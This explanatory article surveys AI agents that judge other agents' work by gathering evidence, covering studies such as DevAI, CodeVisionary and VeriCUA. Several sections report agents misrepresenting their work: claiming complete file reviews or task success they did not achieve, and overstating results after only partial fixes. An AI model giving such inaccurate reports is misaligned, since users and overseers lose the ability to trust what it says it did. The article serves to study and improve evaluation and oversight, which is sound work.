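# Agent-as-a-judge: AI agents that grade other agents by gathering evidence

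## What an agent judge is and what a text-only judge cannot see

An agent judge is an AI system that grades another AI system's work and runs its own checks before giving a verdict. It may open the files the other system produced, run the code, operate the finished application or look up a claim in the documentation. The research literature mostly calls this "Agent-as-a-Judge". The older and more common automatic grader is the text-only judge, known in the literature as "LLM-as-a-Judge". It is a language model that reads the material in its prompt and returns a score or a preference, but cannot obtain any further information.

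An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a database and reading what they return. The agent under test is the one whose work the judge grades. Its trajectory is the step-by-step record of what it thought, did and got back from its environment. Its workspace is whatever it leaves behind, such as files, database records and the state of an application. Most agents also finish with a short message to the user saying what they did.

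Graders usually split a task into requirements, which are single conditions a judge can check, such as "the script saves its chart in the results folder". The rubric is the full set of requirements, with any weights and dependencies. A verdict is the judge's answer on one requirement or the whole task, most often "satisfied" or "unsatisfied".

### Judging from a fixed packet of text

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave text-only judging its name and its first systematic study. In the study, GPT-4 graded chatbots' answers by picking the better of two, scoring one on its own, or comparing one with a reference solution. On open-ended questions, it matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. It also had biases. When it saw two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same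 judgment in only 65% of cases.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this kind of judging as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the work under evaluation (an answer, a patch, a whole trajectory), $C$ is the context supplied with it (the task, a rubric, reference answers, examples), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge can use only $x$, $C$, and what the model learned in training.

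A small test by Zheng and colleagues suggests how much a judge's accuracy can depend on $C$. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a math question in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, the same model did so in 3 of 20.

### A good report on an empty file

Suppose a user asks an agent to convert `sales.csv`, which holds 12,000 records, into a spreadsheet named `sales.xlsx`. The agent writes and runs a script that creates `sales.xlsx` but fails on a date it cannot parse, leaving the file at zero bytes. The script suppresses the error and exits normally. The agent assumes from the normal exit that the script worked and tells the user that all 12,000 records are now in the spreadsheet.

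A text-only judge that reads the task and the closing message has no reason to fail this work. Adding the trajectory helps only a little, because it shows a script that ran and exited without an error. A careful reader of the code might suspect the error handling but could not tell whether the work had failed. An agent judge can find out by listing the folder.

The example is invented, but real agents also give misleading reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files that fit in the models' context windows. They counted a file as read if a tool had returned even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. It explicitly claimed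 a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the unread files in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

Passing tests also don't prove that the work is complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases from practice, and its largest category is overstated success, with 69.3% of the claims. In one case, an agent changed a web form and its backend to use a dropdown menu, got a clean build and reported "All changes are in place", but separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. In another, a task required the same database indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent announced that everything was complete, but its code returned early for some tables without ensuring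 the indexes existed.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether text-only judges notice when an agent falsely claims success. The agents did simulated customer-service tasks, where the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. They claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 48% of the failed retail ones. Five models then judged a sample of trajectories under five prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64, and the judge reached it only after Advani removed the agent's closing message. Confident wording in that message pushed the judges toward "completed" whatever the outcome.

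Missing evidence cannot fully explain this. Adding the full task specification left the best judge at 0.63, while a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the text contained a signal that the judges used poorly. The classifier had mostly learned the vocabulary of the domain, though. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it reached 0.70 at best. The judge models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may well read trajectories better, but that would not help with the empty file, because its size appears nowhere in the text.

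### Two kinds of missing evidence

You et al. distinguish two ways $x$ and $C$ can be insufficient. The first concerns the state of the environment, such as what the files contain, which records are in the database, what the screen shows, and what happens when the code runs. An agent's text may look complete and still disagree with that state, as with the empty spreadsheet.

The other gap is in the judge's knowledge. A medical report may recommend a dosage, and whether that dosage matches current prescribing information depends on a document that is neither in the prompt nor reliably in the model's memory. Inspecting the workspace would not help, so the judge has to look the information up. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a release date that a text-only judge gets wrong and an agent judge verifies with its tools. The benchmark covers both gaps, under the names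 "state verification" and "information acquisition", and also tests whether judges can inspect the critical steps in a trajectory.

It is harder to tell whether a judge lacks knowledge than whether it lacks a file. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search and code execution for choosing the better of two answers. The tools helped in many cases but not all. On long factual answers, a GPT-4o judge with a minimal prompt picked the right answer 63% of the time, and fact-checking raised this to 81%. With a longer prompt, which among other things asked the model to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without tools. Fact-checking then added only two points, so some of the apparent gap in knowledge was due to the prompt.

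If evaluators know in advance which evidence will decide the question, they can have a script collect it and add it to $C$ instead of using an agent judge. Smyth and colleagues did this in their study of file reviews. A script worked out from the tool calls which files the agent had read, and a text-only judge compared that list with the agent's report without seeing the workspace. This worked because the question was the same in every run. An agent judge is more useful when the decisive evidence differs from case to case, or when nobody knows in advance where it will be.

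### The checking loop

You and colleagues describe an agent judge as a loop over an evaluation state $s_t$, which holds what the judge knows after $t$ checks. The starting state $s_0$ contains the work and any initial context. A policy $\pi$ chooses the next check in light of the current state:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The check returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, which may be the contents of a file, a passage from a web page or the finding of another judge. A function $u$ then adds the observation to what the judge already knew:

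$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

After $T$ checks the judge stops, and a last function $g$ turns the final state into a verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

In the spreadsheet example, $s_0$ contains the task, the requirement that all 12,000 records be in `sales.xlsx`, and the agent's closing message. The judge first lists the folder and observes that the file is zero bytes. That is enough for a verdict of "unsatisfied", so $T = 1$. If the file had been a plausible size, the judge would have needed to open it, count the rows, and perhaps compare a few with the original.

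The policy can be as simple as a fixed list of checks, or the judge can use each observation to decide what to look at next and whether to continue. When $T = 0$, the judge runs no checks and the loop reduces to text-only judging.

The equations alone are too permissive, because a system that asks a model for an overall score ten times and averages the results also has actions, observations and a state. You et al. therefore require at least one step to obtain evidence, test a specific claim or constraint, or reconsider a judgment using the findings or reasons from another check. The result must feed into later assessment or the verdict. Repeated scoring followed by a vote does not meet this requirement, even if the copies of the model have different roles, such as "critic" or "scientist", and score the same work independently. A checking plan that the judge writes but never carries out does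 not meet it either. A fixed pipeline that always runs the tests before a model reads the results qualifies.

This rule is stricter than the approach in the same team's January 2026 survey, also titled *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*. That survey noted that researchers often use the word "agent" loosely, and it sorted systems by degree of autonomy, from fixed workflows to judges that revise their own rubrics. The newer rule is based on what the judge checks and what it does with the result, and it treats autonomy separately.

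Under this definition, a panel, meaning several judges whose findings go into one verdict, counts as an agent judge if its members read and answer one another's criticisms, even when they see only the text in their prompts. Such a panel may reason better than a single judge, but like a text-only judge, it has no access to the empty file. Readers therefore can't tell what a judge can observe from the label "agent judge" alone.

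### Where the idea came from

In September 2024, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described working "evaluator agents" in *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*. These agents have access to the same browser, command line and code editor as Devin. One task was to build a dashboard in Grafana, a tool for displaying live data, and feed it through Prometheus, a program that collects measurements. The evaluator had to log in to the dashboard, confirm that it contained more than five graphs, and find a gauge for total GPU power showing within 10% of 170 kW. It then had to check whether Prometheus was running, read its logs and locate its configuration file.

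Cognition generally preferred ordinary tests where available, because they are deterministic and easy to use. But there are several legitimate ways to install Prometheus, and a script covering them all would have been hard to write. The evaluator could try the likely ones and reason about the output. It combined its findings into a score between 0 and 1, which the company averaged over repeated runs of both Devin and the evaluator. To keep the evaluators reliable, the company gave them detailed instructions with as few steps as possible and measured their precision and recall on cases with known answers. People also reviewed the proof the evaluators collected, such as screenshots.

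Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues named the method in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (October 2024) and tested it on 55 programming tasks. In a footnote, they say that Cognition's post, published three weeks before they submitted the paper, has very similar ideas.

### How to score a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, answers that they treat as correct because people agreed on them or because a checking script produced them. An invented judge that has graded 100 requirements might get these results:

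| | Reference: satisfied | Reference: unsatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: satisfied | 15 | 10 (false passes) | 25 |
| Judge: unsatisfied | 5 (false fails) | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, here (15 + 70) / 100 = 85%. Zhuge and colleagues call it the "alignment rate". Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, 15 / 25 = 60%. Recall is the share of the satisfied requirements that the judge recognizes, 15 / 20 = 75%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a single number that is high only if both are:

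$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

An agreement rate of 85% is less impressive if a judge that rejected everything would get 80%. Zhuge and colleagues ran into this problem when one of the agents they tested met so few requirements that a text-only judge reached 84% agreement, since rejecting most of the work was usually right. They recommend looking at precision and recall together instead.

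Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on how the verdicts are used. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of web agents, uses precision as its main measure because developers may want to train new models on the runs that a judge accepts. For that use, adding a failed run to the training data is worse than leaving out a good one.

Shi and colleagues use F1, which can also mislead because it ignores correct rejections (the 70 in the table). A lenient judge therefore scores too well when much of the work is good. If half of the requirements are satisfied, a judge that passes everything without looking has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 as the judge in the table.

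## The first agent judge and its test on 55 programming tasks

Zhuge and colleagues, a team from Meta and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, wanted to grade coding agents on whole projects. The popular tests of the time suited smaller jobs, such as the short algorithmic problems in HumanEval. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs an existing program, but the test records only whether the repair worked, so developers learn little about where a failed attempt went wrong. An expert can review a project step by step, but that takes hours. The team built an agent judge to do this review, then compared it with three people and a text-only judge. The final version of the paper, published in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), includes several checks that the October 2024 preprint lacks.

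### What DevAI asks for

The team wrote a new benchmark, DevAI, for the comparison. In each of its 55 tasks, an agent must build a small AI application, such as a sales forecaster, a program that repaints the Mona Lisa in the style of The Starry Night, or a tool that recognizes emotions in recorded speech. The agent gets the request as ordinary text and has 30 minutes, including the time its code takes to run. The team also wrote 365 requirements and 125 preferences. Preferences are softer criteria, such as that a stylized image be "visually appealing", and don't count toward the published scores.

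Task 51 comes from a demonstration of Devin that Cognition had published. It asks the agent to follow a blog post about hiding text in pictures, and it has three requirements:

- R0: follow the post to set up an image-generating script in `src/visualize.py`.
- R1: make the images 1080p and save them in `results/`.
- R2: create images that hide the word "FUTURE" and save them in `results/`.

R1 depends on R0, and R2 depends on R1. The dependencies in the other tasks also follow the usual order of an AI project, which is to load the data, train a model and then draw charts.

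The authors wanted each requirement to have a clear yes-or-no answer, so most requirements name the file or folder where the evidence should be. They also chose not to grade how well the finished models perform, because agents could easily overfit to tasks this small and well studied. In the speech task, for instance, one requirement is that the agent save the recognition accuracy in a certain text file, which the agent can meet even if its model guesses at random.

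### Three coding agents and three evaluators

The agents under test were MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, three popular open-source systems. All three used GPT-4o as the underlying model but organized the work differently.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $1.19 | $3.92 | $6.38 |
| Average time per task | 13 min | 27 min | 6 min |
| Code files saved per task | 0.42 | 3.84 | 2.53 |
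| Requirements met | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Requirements met, along with all prerequisites | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Tasks with every requirement met | 0 | 1 | 1 |

MetaGPT saved so few code files that most of its workspaces can't have contained any. That alone would make it fail many requirements, since they ask for code at a particular path.

The last three rows come from human graders, three of the paper's authors, who examined every workspace and also had the trajectories. They discussed basic standards beforehand but worked with minimal instructions, because the team wanted to see how much graders normally differ. Pairs of graders disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as overlooking an error message, and others came from reading an ambiguous requirement differently.

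This first round took the three evaluators 58 hours in total. They then met for 9.5 hours and argued over their differences until they agreed on every verdict. These verdicts, called the human consensus, are the reference labels for everything that follows.

### One requirement, step by step

The team designed eight modules for the judge and kept five. R0 of task 51, the script in `src/visualize.py`, shows what each one does.

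1. **Graph** maps the workspace, including its files and the dependencies between them.
2. **Locate** gives a language model this map and the text of R0, and the model returns the paths of up to five relevant files. For R0 the obvious one is `src/visualize.py`.
3. **Read** opens those files. It handles 33 formats, including code, images, video and documents.
4. **Retrieve** searches the trajectory for the most recent steps in which the agent ran, loaded or saved the files, and extracts any errors or warnings.
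5. **Ask** puts R0 and the collected evidence into a prompt. The model answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and adds a short justification that should cite specific code, data or output.

The team dropped the other three modules after testing them. Search looked for relevant code snippets across the project, memory stored earlier verdicts for use in later ones, and planning chose the judge's next action. Without planning, the judge follows much the same steps for every requirement. The model picks which files to read, but it doesn't then look elsewhere based on what it finds in them.

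None of the eight modules runs the submitted code. Retrieve can detect a crash only if the agent under test ran the script and the trajectory recorded the crash. Zhuge and colleagues note that OpenHands sometimes didn't execute its files, which leaves nothing to retrieve. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) describes DevAI as focused on checking program execution and output format, but this judge checks execution only through the trajectory. No module opens web pages either, so the judge can't read the blog post that R0 refers to and has to rely on the trajectory or on what the model learned in training.

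The judge also worked only after the agents had stopped. The 2025 survey *When AIs Judge AIs* says that agent judges often run alongside the agent under test and monitor each decision. Zhuge and colleagues hoped that agents would one day use a judge's feedback to fix problems as they worked, but did not try this in the experiment.

### Agreement with the human consensus

The team tested both automatic judges with and without the agents' trajectories. The table below gives agreement rates. For comparison, it also includes a judge that always answers "unsatisfied" and the human evaluators' verdicts from before their debate.

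| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsatisfied" | 77.87% | 55.20% | 57.11% |
| Text-only judge, no trajectories | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| Agent judge, no trajectories | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
| Text-only judge, with trajectories | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Agent judge, with trajectories | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
| Individual evaluators, average | 89.34% | 84.88% | 85.70% |
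| Best individual evaluator | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
| Majority vote of the three | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |

(The paper's running text gives 92.07% as the agent judge's result on OpenHands, but that figure belongs to MetaGPT.)

The first row gives the baseline for each agent. The consensus accepted only 22.13% of MetaGPT's requirements, so rejecting everything would match 77.87% of the labels, and the text-only judge's 84.15% is only 6 points better. The consensus accepted 42.89% of OpenHands's requirements, so rejecting everything would match 57.11% of the labels. The text-only judge beats that by 3 points and the agent judge by 33.

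The agent judge scored 88.52% on MetaGPT's work and 90.44% on OpenHands's, but its advantage over a judge that rejects everything was much larger on OpenHands's. It made less than a quarter as many errors as that judge on OpenHands's work, compared with about half as many on MetaGPT's.

### False passes and false fails

Zhuge and colleagues also report "judge shift", the gap between the share of requirements a judge accepts and the share the consensus accepts. On OpenHands without trajectories, it is 0.27 percentage points for the agent judge and 31.42 for the text-only judge. Judge shift compares only totals, so a judge can have a small shift and still make many errors. The agent judge was wrong on about 35 requirements here, but its false passes and false fails almost canceled out.

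Together, the shift and the agreement rate reveal how many errors of each kind a judge made. Let $h$ be the share of requirements the consensus accepts, $j$ the share the judge accepts, and $a$ the agreement rate. Let $p$ and $f$ be false passes and false fails, as shares of all requirements. Every disagreement is one or the other. A false pass raises the judge's total and a false fail lowers it, so

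$$p + f = 1 - a, \qquad p - f = j - h$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{(1 - a) + (j - h)}{2}, \qquad f = \frac{(1 - a) - (j - h)}{2}$$

The agent judge accepted 42.62% of OpenHands's requirements, which gives $p \approx 4.6\%$ and $f \approx 4.9\%$. The text-only judge accepted 11.47%, which gives $p \approx 4.1\%$ and $f \approx 35.5\%$. The two judges wrongly passed similar numbers of requirements, but the text-only judge wrongly failed about seven times as many as the agent judge.

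The same arithmetic gives approximate precision and recall for all three agents, again without trajectories:

| Precision / recall | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only judge | 66% / 58% | 90% / 25% | 64% / 17% |
| Agent judge | 71% / 81% | 77% / 91% | 89% / 89% |

On GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, the agent judge gained mostly by recognizing good work that the text-only judge rejected. But it was too lenient with GPT-Pilot, accepting 53.00% of the requirements when the consensus accepted 44.80%. About 12% of its verdicts there were false passes, compared with about 1% for the text-only judge. One human evaluator noted that GPT-Pilot often used dummy data paths, which might explain some of the false passes. A developer who wanted only reliable successes from GPT-Pilot would have done better with the text-only judge, which accepted few requirements.

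### What the trajectories added

With trajectories, the agent judge's agreement rate rose by about 4 points on MetaGPT and 3 on GPT-Pilot but barely changed on OpenHands. On GPT-Pilot, its false passes fell from about 12% of verdicts to under 8%, and its total came much closer to the human total.

The effect on the text-only judge was less consistent. The judge gained 7 points on GPT-Pilot and 10 on OpenHands but lost 15 on MetaGPT, where it scored below a judge that rejects everything. Its false passes on MetaGPT rose from about 7% of verdicts to 19%. Confident closing messages may be the cause, as in Advani's customer-service tasks, but the DevAI figures alone aren't enough to tell.

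The judge's results also depend on which part of a long trajectory is cut. On GPT-Pilot, the agent judge reached 86.61% when the team cut the beginning, but only 82.51% when they cut the end, worse than the 83.88% it reached with no trajectory. The last steps contain the most information about the final state of the project. Within a single step, cutting the middle worked best, because error messages tend to appear early in the output, while the file paths and exact locations of the errors tend to appear near the end.

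These gains may be hard to get in practice. The team had to write special code to record the trajectories and describes such data as nearly inaccessible in practical situations.

### Comparison with individual people

Zhuge and colleagues conclude that their judge could be more useful than the average human evaluator working alone. It beat the evaluators' average on all three agents when it had trajectories, but only on OpenHands when it didn't.

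One evaluator, called cn9o in the paper, lowers the average, with agreement rates between 76% and 83%. The other two scored between 87% and 93%. When given trajectories, the agent judge scored about the same as the weaker of these two. It beat the stronger one only on OpenHands, by less than a point.

The comparison also somewhat favors the human evaluators, because the consensus was developed from their own first-round verdicts. The majority vote, which came closer to the consensus than any automatic judge did, benefits even more from this.

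### Which modules helped

To see what each module contributed, the team added them one at a time and measured agreement on OpenHands's work.

| Module added | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Ask alone | 65.03% |
| Graph | 75.95% |
| Read | 82.24% |
| Locate | 90.44% |
| Search (then removed) | 86.06% |
| Retrieve | 90.16% |
| Planning | 88.52% |
| Memory | 87.97% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from finding and opening the right files. With the ask module alone, the judge did only a little better than the text-only judge's 60.38%. Once it had the project map, the file contents and a way to pick the relevant files, it reached 90.44%, and no later addition improved on that. These figures don't show exactly how much each module contributed, because the gain from one depends on which others are already in place. The locate module, for example, might have added much less before the judge could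 read files.

Adding search lowered the judge's agreement by more than 4 percentage points. The search used keyword ranking to pick three snippets of code, and the authors first suspected that it was picking the wrong ones. Replacing it with a method that compares meanings raised agreement to 87.70%, still below the result without search. They concluded that the workspaces were too small to need search, since all of a workspace's code usually fit in the model's context window. They expect search to be more useful in larger projects.

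The researchers attribute the effect of memory to past errors carrying forward. If the judge wrongly accepts one requirement and remembers that verdict, it may be too ready to accept the requirements that build on it. This is plausible, but memory lowered agreement by only 0.55 points, or about two verdicts. The researchers call memory "detrimental" in the main text but say in the appendix only that it brought no improvement, which fits the numbers better. Planning lowered agreement by about six verdicts. They suspect that unstable plans led the judge to collect inconsistent evidence.

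The choice of language model mattered less than the modules did. Zhuge and colleagues reran the judge with other models for the ICML version. Agreement ranged from 87.76% with Llama 3.2 to 92.95% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 90.16%. The judge and the agents under test shared a model in the main experiment, but the result doesn't seem to depend on that.

### What the judging cost

| | Time | Cost |
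|---|---|---|
| Three people, including the debate | 86.5 hours | $1,297.50 |
| Agent judge | 118 minutes | $30.58 |
| Text-only judge | 11 minutes | $29.63 |

The human figure assumes pay of $15 an hour, which is low for an AI expert, although the team later paid ten graduate students slightly less for similar work. On these numbers, the agent judge uses a little over 2% of the time and money that people do.

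The 86.5 hours, however, covered three evaluators and a debate, whereas the agent judge's accuracy is closer to that of one person working alone. Each evaluator spent between 16.5 and 22 hours on the first round, which would cost between $248 and $330 at $15 an hour. The judge therefore costs roughly a tenth as much as one evaluator.

The agent judge took about eleven times as long as the text-only judge but cost only a dollar more. According to the paper, the text-only judge's prompts were expensive because it had no modules to select relevant material. Both judges were cheap compared with the work they graded, since running one agent through all 55 tasks cost about $211 on average.

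### How far to trust the reference labels

All of these agreement rates depend on labels from three of the paper's authors. The ICML version reports a check in which the ten graduate students, who had no direct connection to the project, graded seven of OpenHands's workspaces, covering 42 requirements. Their majority vote matched the authors' consensus on 40 of the 42 (95.23%). The sample is small and covers one agent, but the result is some evidence that the labels don't just reflect the authors' preferences.

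Some labels still depend on how the evaluators interpreted a requirement. One speech-recognition task required the agent to tune the learning rate and batch size, two settings that control training, in `src/train.py`. The agent judge found that the file set both values and accepted the work. The evaluators rejected it by consensus because they took "tuned" to mean that the values should adjust dynamically. This counts as a false pass in the experiment, though the wording allows either reading.

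The agents' work also covers a narrow range, consisting entirely of small AI projects with only hundreds of lines of code per workspace. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents* notes that DevAI does not assess overall engineering quality. Shi and colleagues have since tested agent judges on 155 tasks in three other domains, using 516 trajectories.

A more basic difficulty is that the evaluators may have run little of the code. Each later described how they had reached their verdicts. Evaluator cn9o ran nothing and judged the code by reading it. Another, 231a, saw no need to run the code when deciding whether an agent had completed a task. Only the third, 38bb, listed working code as a condition for accepting a requirement, but went back to reading when earlier failures made the code impossible to run. In the first round, each evaluator spent an average of about seven minutes per workspace,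 which left little time to rerun any training.

Of the three evaluators, 38bb came closest to the consensus on every agent and cn9o was the furthest from it. That might be because 38bb ran code, but the evaluators also differed in how strictly they read the requirements, and three people are too few to separate the effects of these two differences.

The agreement rates are therefore mainly evidence that the agent judge can read a project much as a careful person would, and weaker evidence that it can tell whether the software works. If a script looks correct but crashes on its first real input, the judge and a human reader may both accept it, which would count as agreement.

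## Running code and inspecting the files and databases left behind

The judge that Zhuge and colleagues built never ran the code it graded. Other agent judges run the code themselves, or query the files and databases the agent under test left behind. This gives direct evidence of what the software does, provided the judge tests the right thing under the right conditions.

### From a requirement to a verdict

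The agent converting `sales.csv` into a spreadsheet had to include all 12,000 records in `sales.xlsx`. An execution-based judge could check this requirement in five steps.

1. Restore the final state in isolation. The judge works on a copy of the workspace, usually in a container, which is a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs. If nobody saved the workspace, evaluators can rebuild it by replaying the agent's recorded actions, as Shi and colleagues do. The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) adds its grading scripts to the container only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read or edit them while it works.
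2. Find out where the evidence would be. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a judge that explores the environment before it writes its list of requirements. If the user asked for a saved note, the judge looks for the folder where the app keeps its notes. That folder is only a place to look, and the judge shouldn't turn it into an extra condition for success.
3. Turn the requirement into a command, a query or a test. For the spreadsheet, a short script can open the file, count the rows and compare a column total with the original. For a database the check might be a query, and for a function it might be a test that supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one.
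4. Run the check and read the output. The judge has to tell a failure of the work from a failure of the check. If the container lacks a library for reading spreadsheets, the script will crash however good the file is.
5. Decide whether the output settles the requirement. A count of 12,000 rows doesn't rule out duplicates, so the judge may need another check.

In the last step, Sun and colleagues' judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. To mark a requirement as met, the judge must observe the resulting state, for example by reading a file or querying a database. The agent's closing message is never enough. To mark a requirement as unmet, the judge needs evidence against it from separate checks. It passes the task if every essential requirement is met and fails it if any is unmet. In the remaining cases, a judge with access to the live machine abstains.

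On Android tasks, this judge decided 82% of the cases and was right in 95.1% of those. A simpler method, where a model writes one checking script per task and runs it once, decided every case and was right in 82.4%. Counting each of the judge's abstentions as a failing verdict lowers its accuracy to 90.5%. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the same comparison gives 79.5% for the judge and 75.9% for the script. The judge could also look at the screen, so its lead isn't entirely due to better use of files and databases.

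### A fault that is hard to see in the code

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that SymPy could not create the point (1, 2) when automatic simplification was off. It raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary.

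SymPy uses the function `im` to get the imaginary part of each coordinate, and raises an error if the result counts as true. With simplification off, `im` always returns something that counts as true, even for ordinary numbers. The coding agent CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check whenever simplification is off.

With this patch the user's example works and the benchmark's tests pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu compared it with the developers' own fix and still couldn't tell from the two changes alone whether it was correct. They had to look up how other parts of the library work. A short test, adapted here from theirs, gives the answer directly:

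```python
def test_imaginary_coordinate():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)
```

`I` is SymPy's imaginary unit, so the library should reject this point. The developers' version raises the error and passes the test, but CodeStory's version creates the point and fails. The original code also rejected the point, so CodeStory's patch removed a safeguard while fixing the reported problem.

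The team found this test by having GPT-4o mini compare the patch with the developers' fix and write tests that would give different results for the two. An agent judge usually has no correct fix to compare with, so it would have to infer from the error message that imaginary coordinates should still fail, and then think to try one.

### CodeVisionary

*An Agent-based Evaluation Framework for Complex Code Generation* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeVisionary, a judge built around checks like these. It grades model-written code on a scale from 0 to 4. The team began with the mistakes of ICE-Score, a text-only judge. ICE-Score gave a 4 to a C program that would not compile because it lacked the header file for its `sleep` function. It also accepted a web page whose menu sends "Option1" while the code looks for "option1". In a program for managing students' grades, it missed a division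 by zero that occurs when there are no courses to average.

CodeVisionary runs on GPT-4o. It first sets up a container with the programming language and libraries that the code needs, splits the request into requirements and writes an evaluation plan. Each step of the plan has a goal and some guidance on which action to take. There are eight kinds of action:

- compile or run the code
- write and run unit tests, which are small tests of single functions
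- run a linter, a program that looks for likely errors without running the code
- take a screenshot of a web page and have a model analyze the image
- click, type or scroll on the page before taking the screenshot
- search the web, for example for a recent feature of a language
- assess qualities such as security and robustness by reading
- run other commands, for example to view files or write test data.

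After each action, the judge writes an analysis of the result and can change its plan. It has up to 40 turns.

Three judges, also GPT-4o, then read the requirements and the analyses. Each gives a score and a reason, sees what the others gave, and negotiates with them for up to four rounds. In a round, a judge can keep or change its score, withdraw an earlier opinion, agree or disagree with another judge, or ask it for clarification, and it must explain each move. The final score is the average of their three scores. The developer gets a report with the result of every step and suggestions for improving the code.

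To test the system, the team had three models each answer 121 difficult tasks from CodeArena, an existing set of programming requests. The resulting 363 samples cover 37 coding scenarios and 23 programming languages. Two experts scored every sample, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then used three correlation coefficients to measure how closely each automatic judge's scores followed the experts'. Pearson's compares the scores themselves, Spearman's compares their rank order, and Kendall's depends on how many pairs of samples the judge and the experts put in the same order. All three are near 0 when the scores are unrelated and reach 1 when they match perfectly.

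| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeVisionary | 0.301 | 0.272 | 0.241 |
| Without running code or tests | 0.205 | 0.193 | 0.170 |
| Without screenshots and interaction | 0.268 | 0.238 | 0.201 |
| Without linters and web search | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| Without the planned procedure | 0.237 | 0.206 | 0.182 |
| Without negotiation | 0.248 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| Best text-only result | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.100 |

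CodeVisionary's lead over the best text-only result is 0.217 on Pearson's coefficient, 0.163 on Spearman's and 0.141 on Kendall's. Its own correlations are still low, and with a Pearson coefficient of 0.301, its scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the experts' scores. The lead is large mainly because the text-only scores were almost unrelated to the experts'.

How much running the code helps depends a lot on the task. On CoNaLa, a set of short Python snippets, ICE-Score reached a Pearson coefficient of 0.655 and CodeVisionary 0.644, though CodeVisionary did slightly better on the other two measures. Running the code seems to help most when the program is longer, or when the fault appears only at compilation or on the screen. For programs in C, Spearman's coefficient rose from −0.106 with text-only judging to 0.348.

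Execution was also the most valuable kind of evidence in the ablations, where the team removed one part at a time. Removing it hurt performance more than letting the judge work freely without the planned procedure. The run without negotiation averaged several scores for each sample, so the judges' discussion seems to have added something that repeated scoring did not. Some of these differences could be noise. In a separate experiment that varied the number of judges, the three-judge version had a Pearson coefficient of 0.365, well above the 0.301 in the main results.

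Across the 363 samples, the judge assessed code just by reading it 652 times, but compiled or ran it only 210 times and used unit tests 84 times. At least 69 samples therefore got neither of the last two checks, although the judge may have run some of them through its general commands.

### TIR-Judge: training a judge to write code

CodeVisionary follows prompts that describe when to use each tool. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to learn when code helps, in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their TIR-Judge can score a single answer, pick the better of two or choose the best of several. It writes reasoning and Python code, reads the output, and repeats until it gives a verdict. The code works on the text of the answers, and the judge has no workspace to inspect.

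In one example, a user asks for a letter written all in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge writes a few lines of code to count them and finds 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second. It picks the first because the second also contains lowercase letters. The same base model, without the training or the code, counts 23 and 20, marks both answers as failing, and picks the second.

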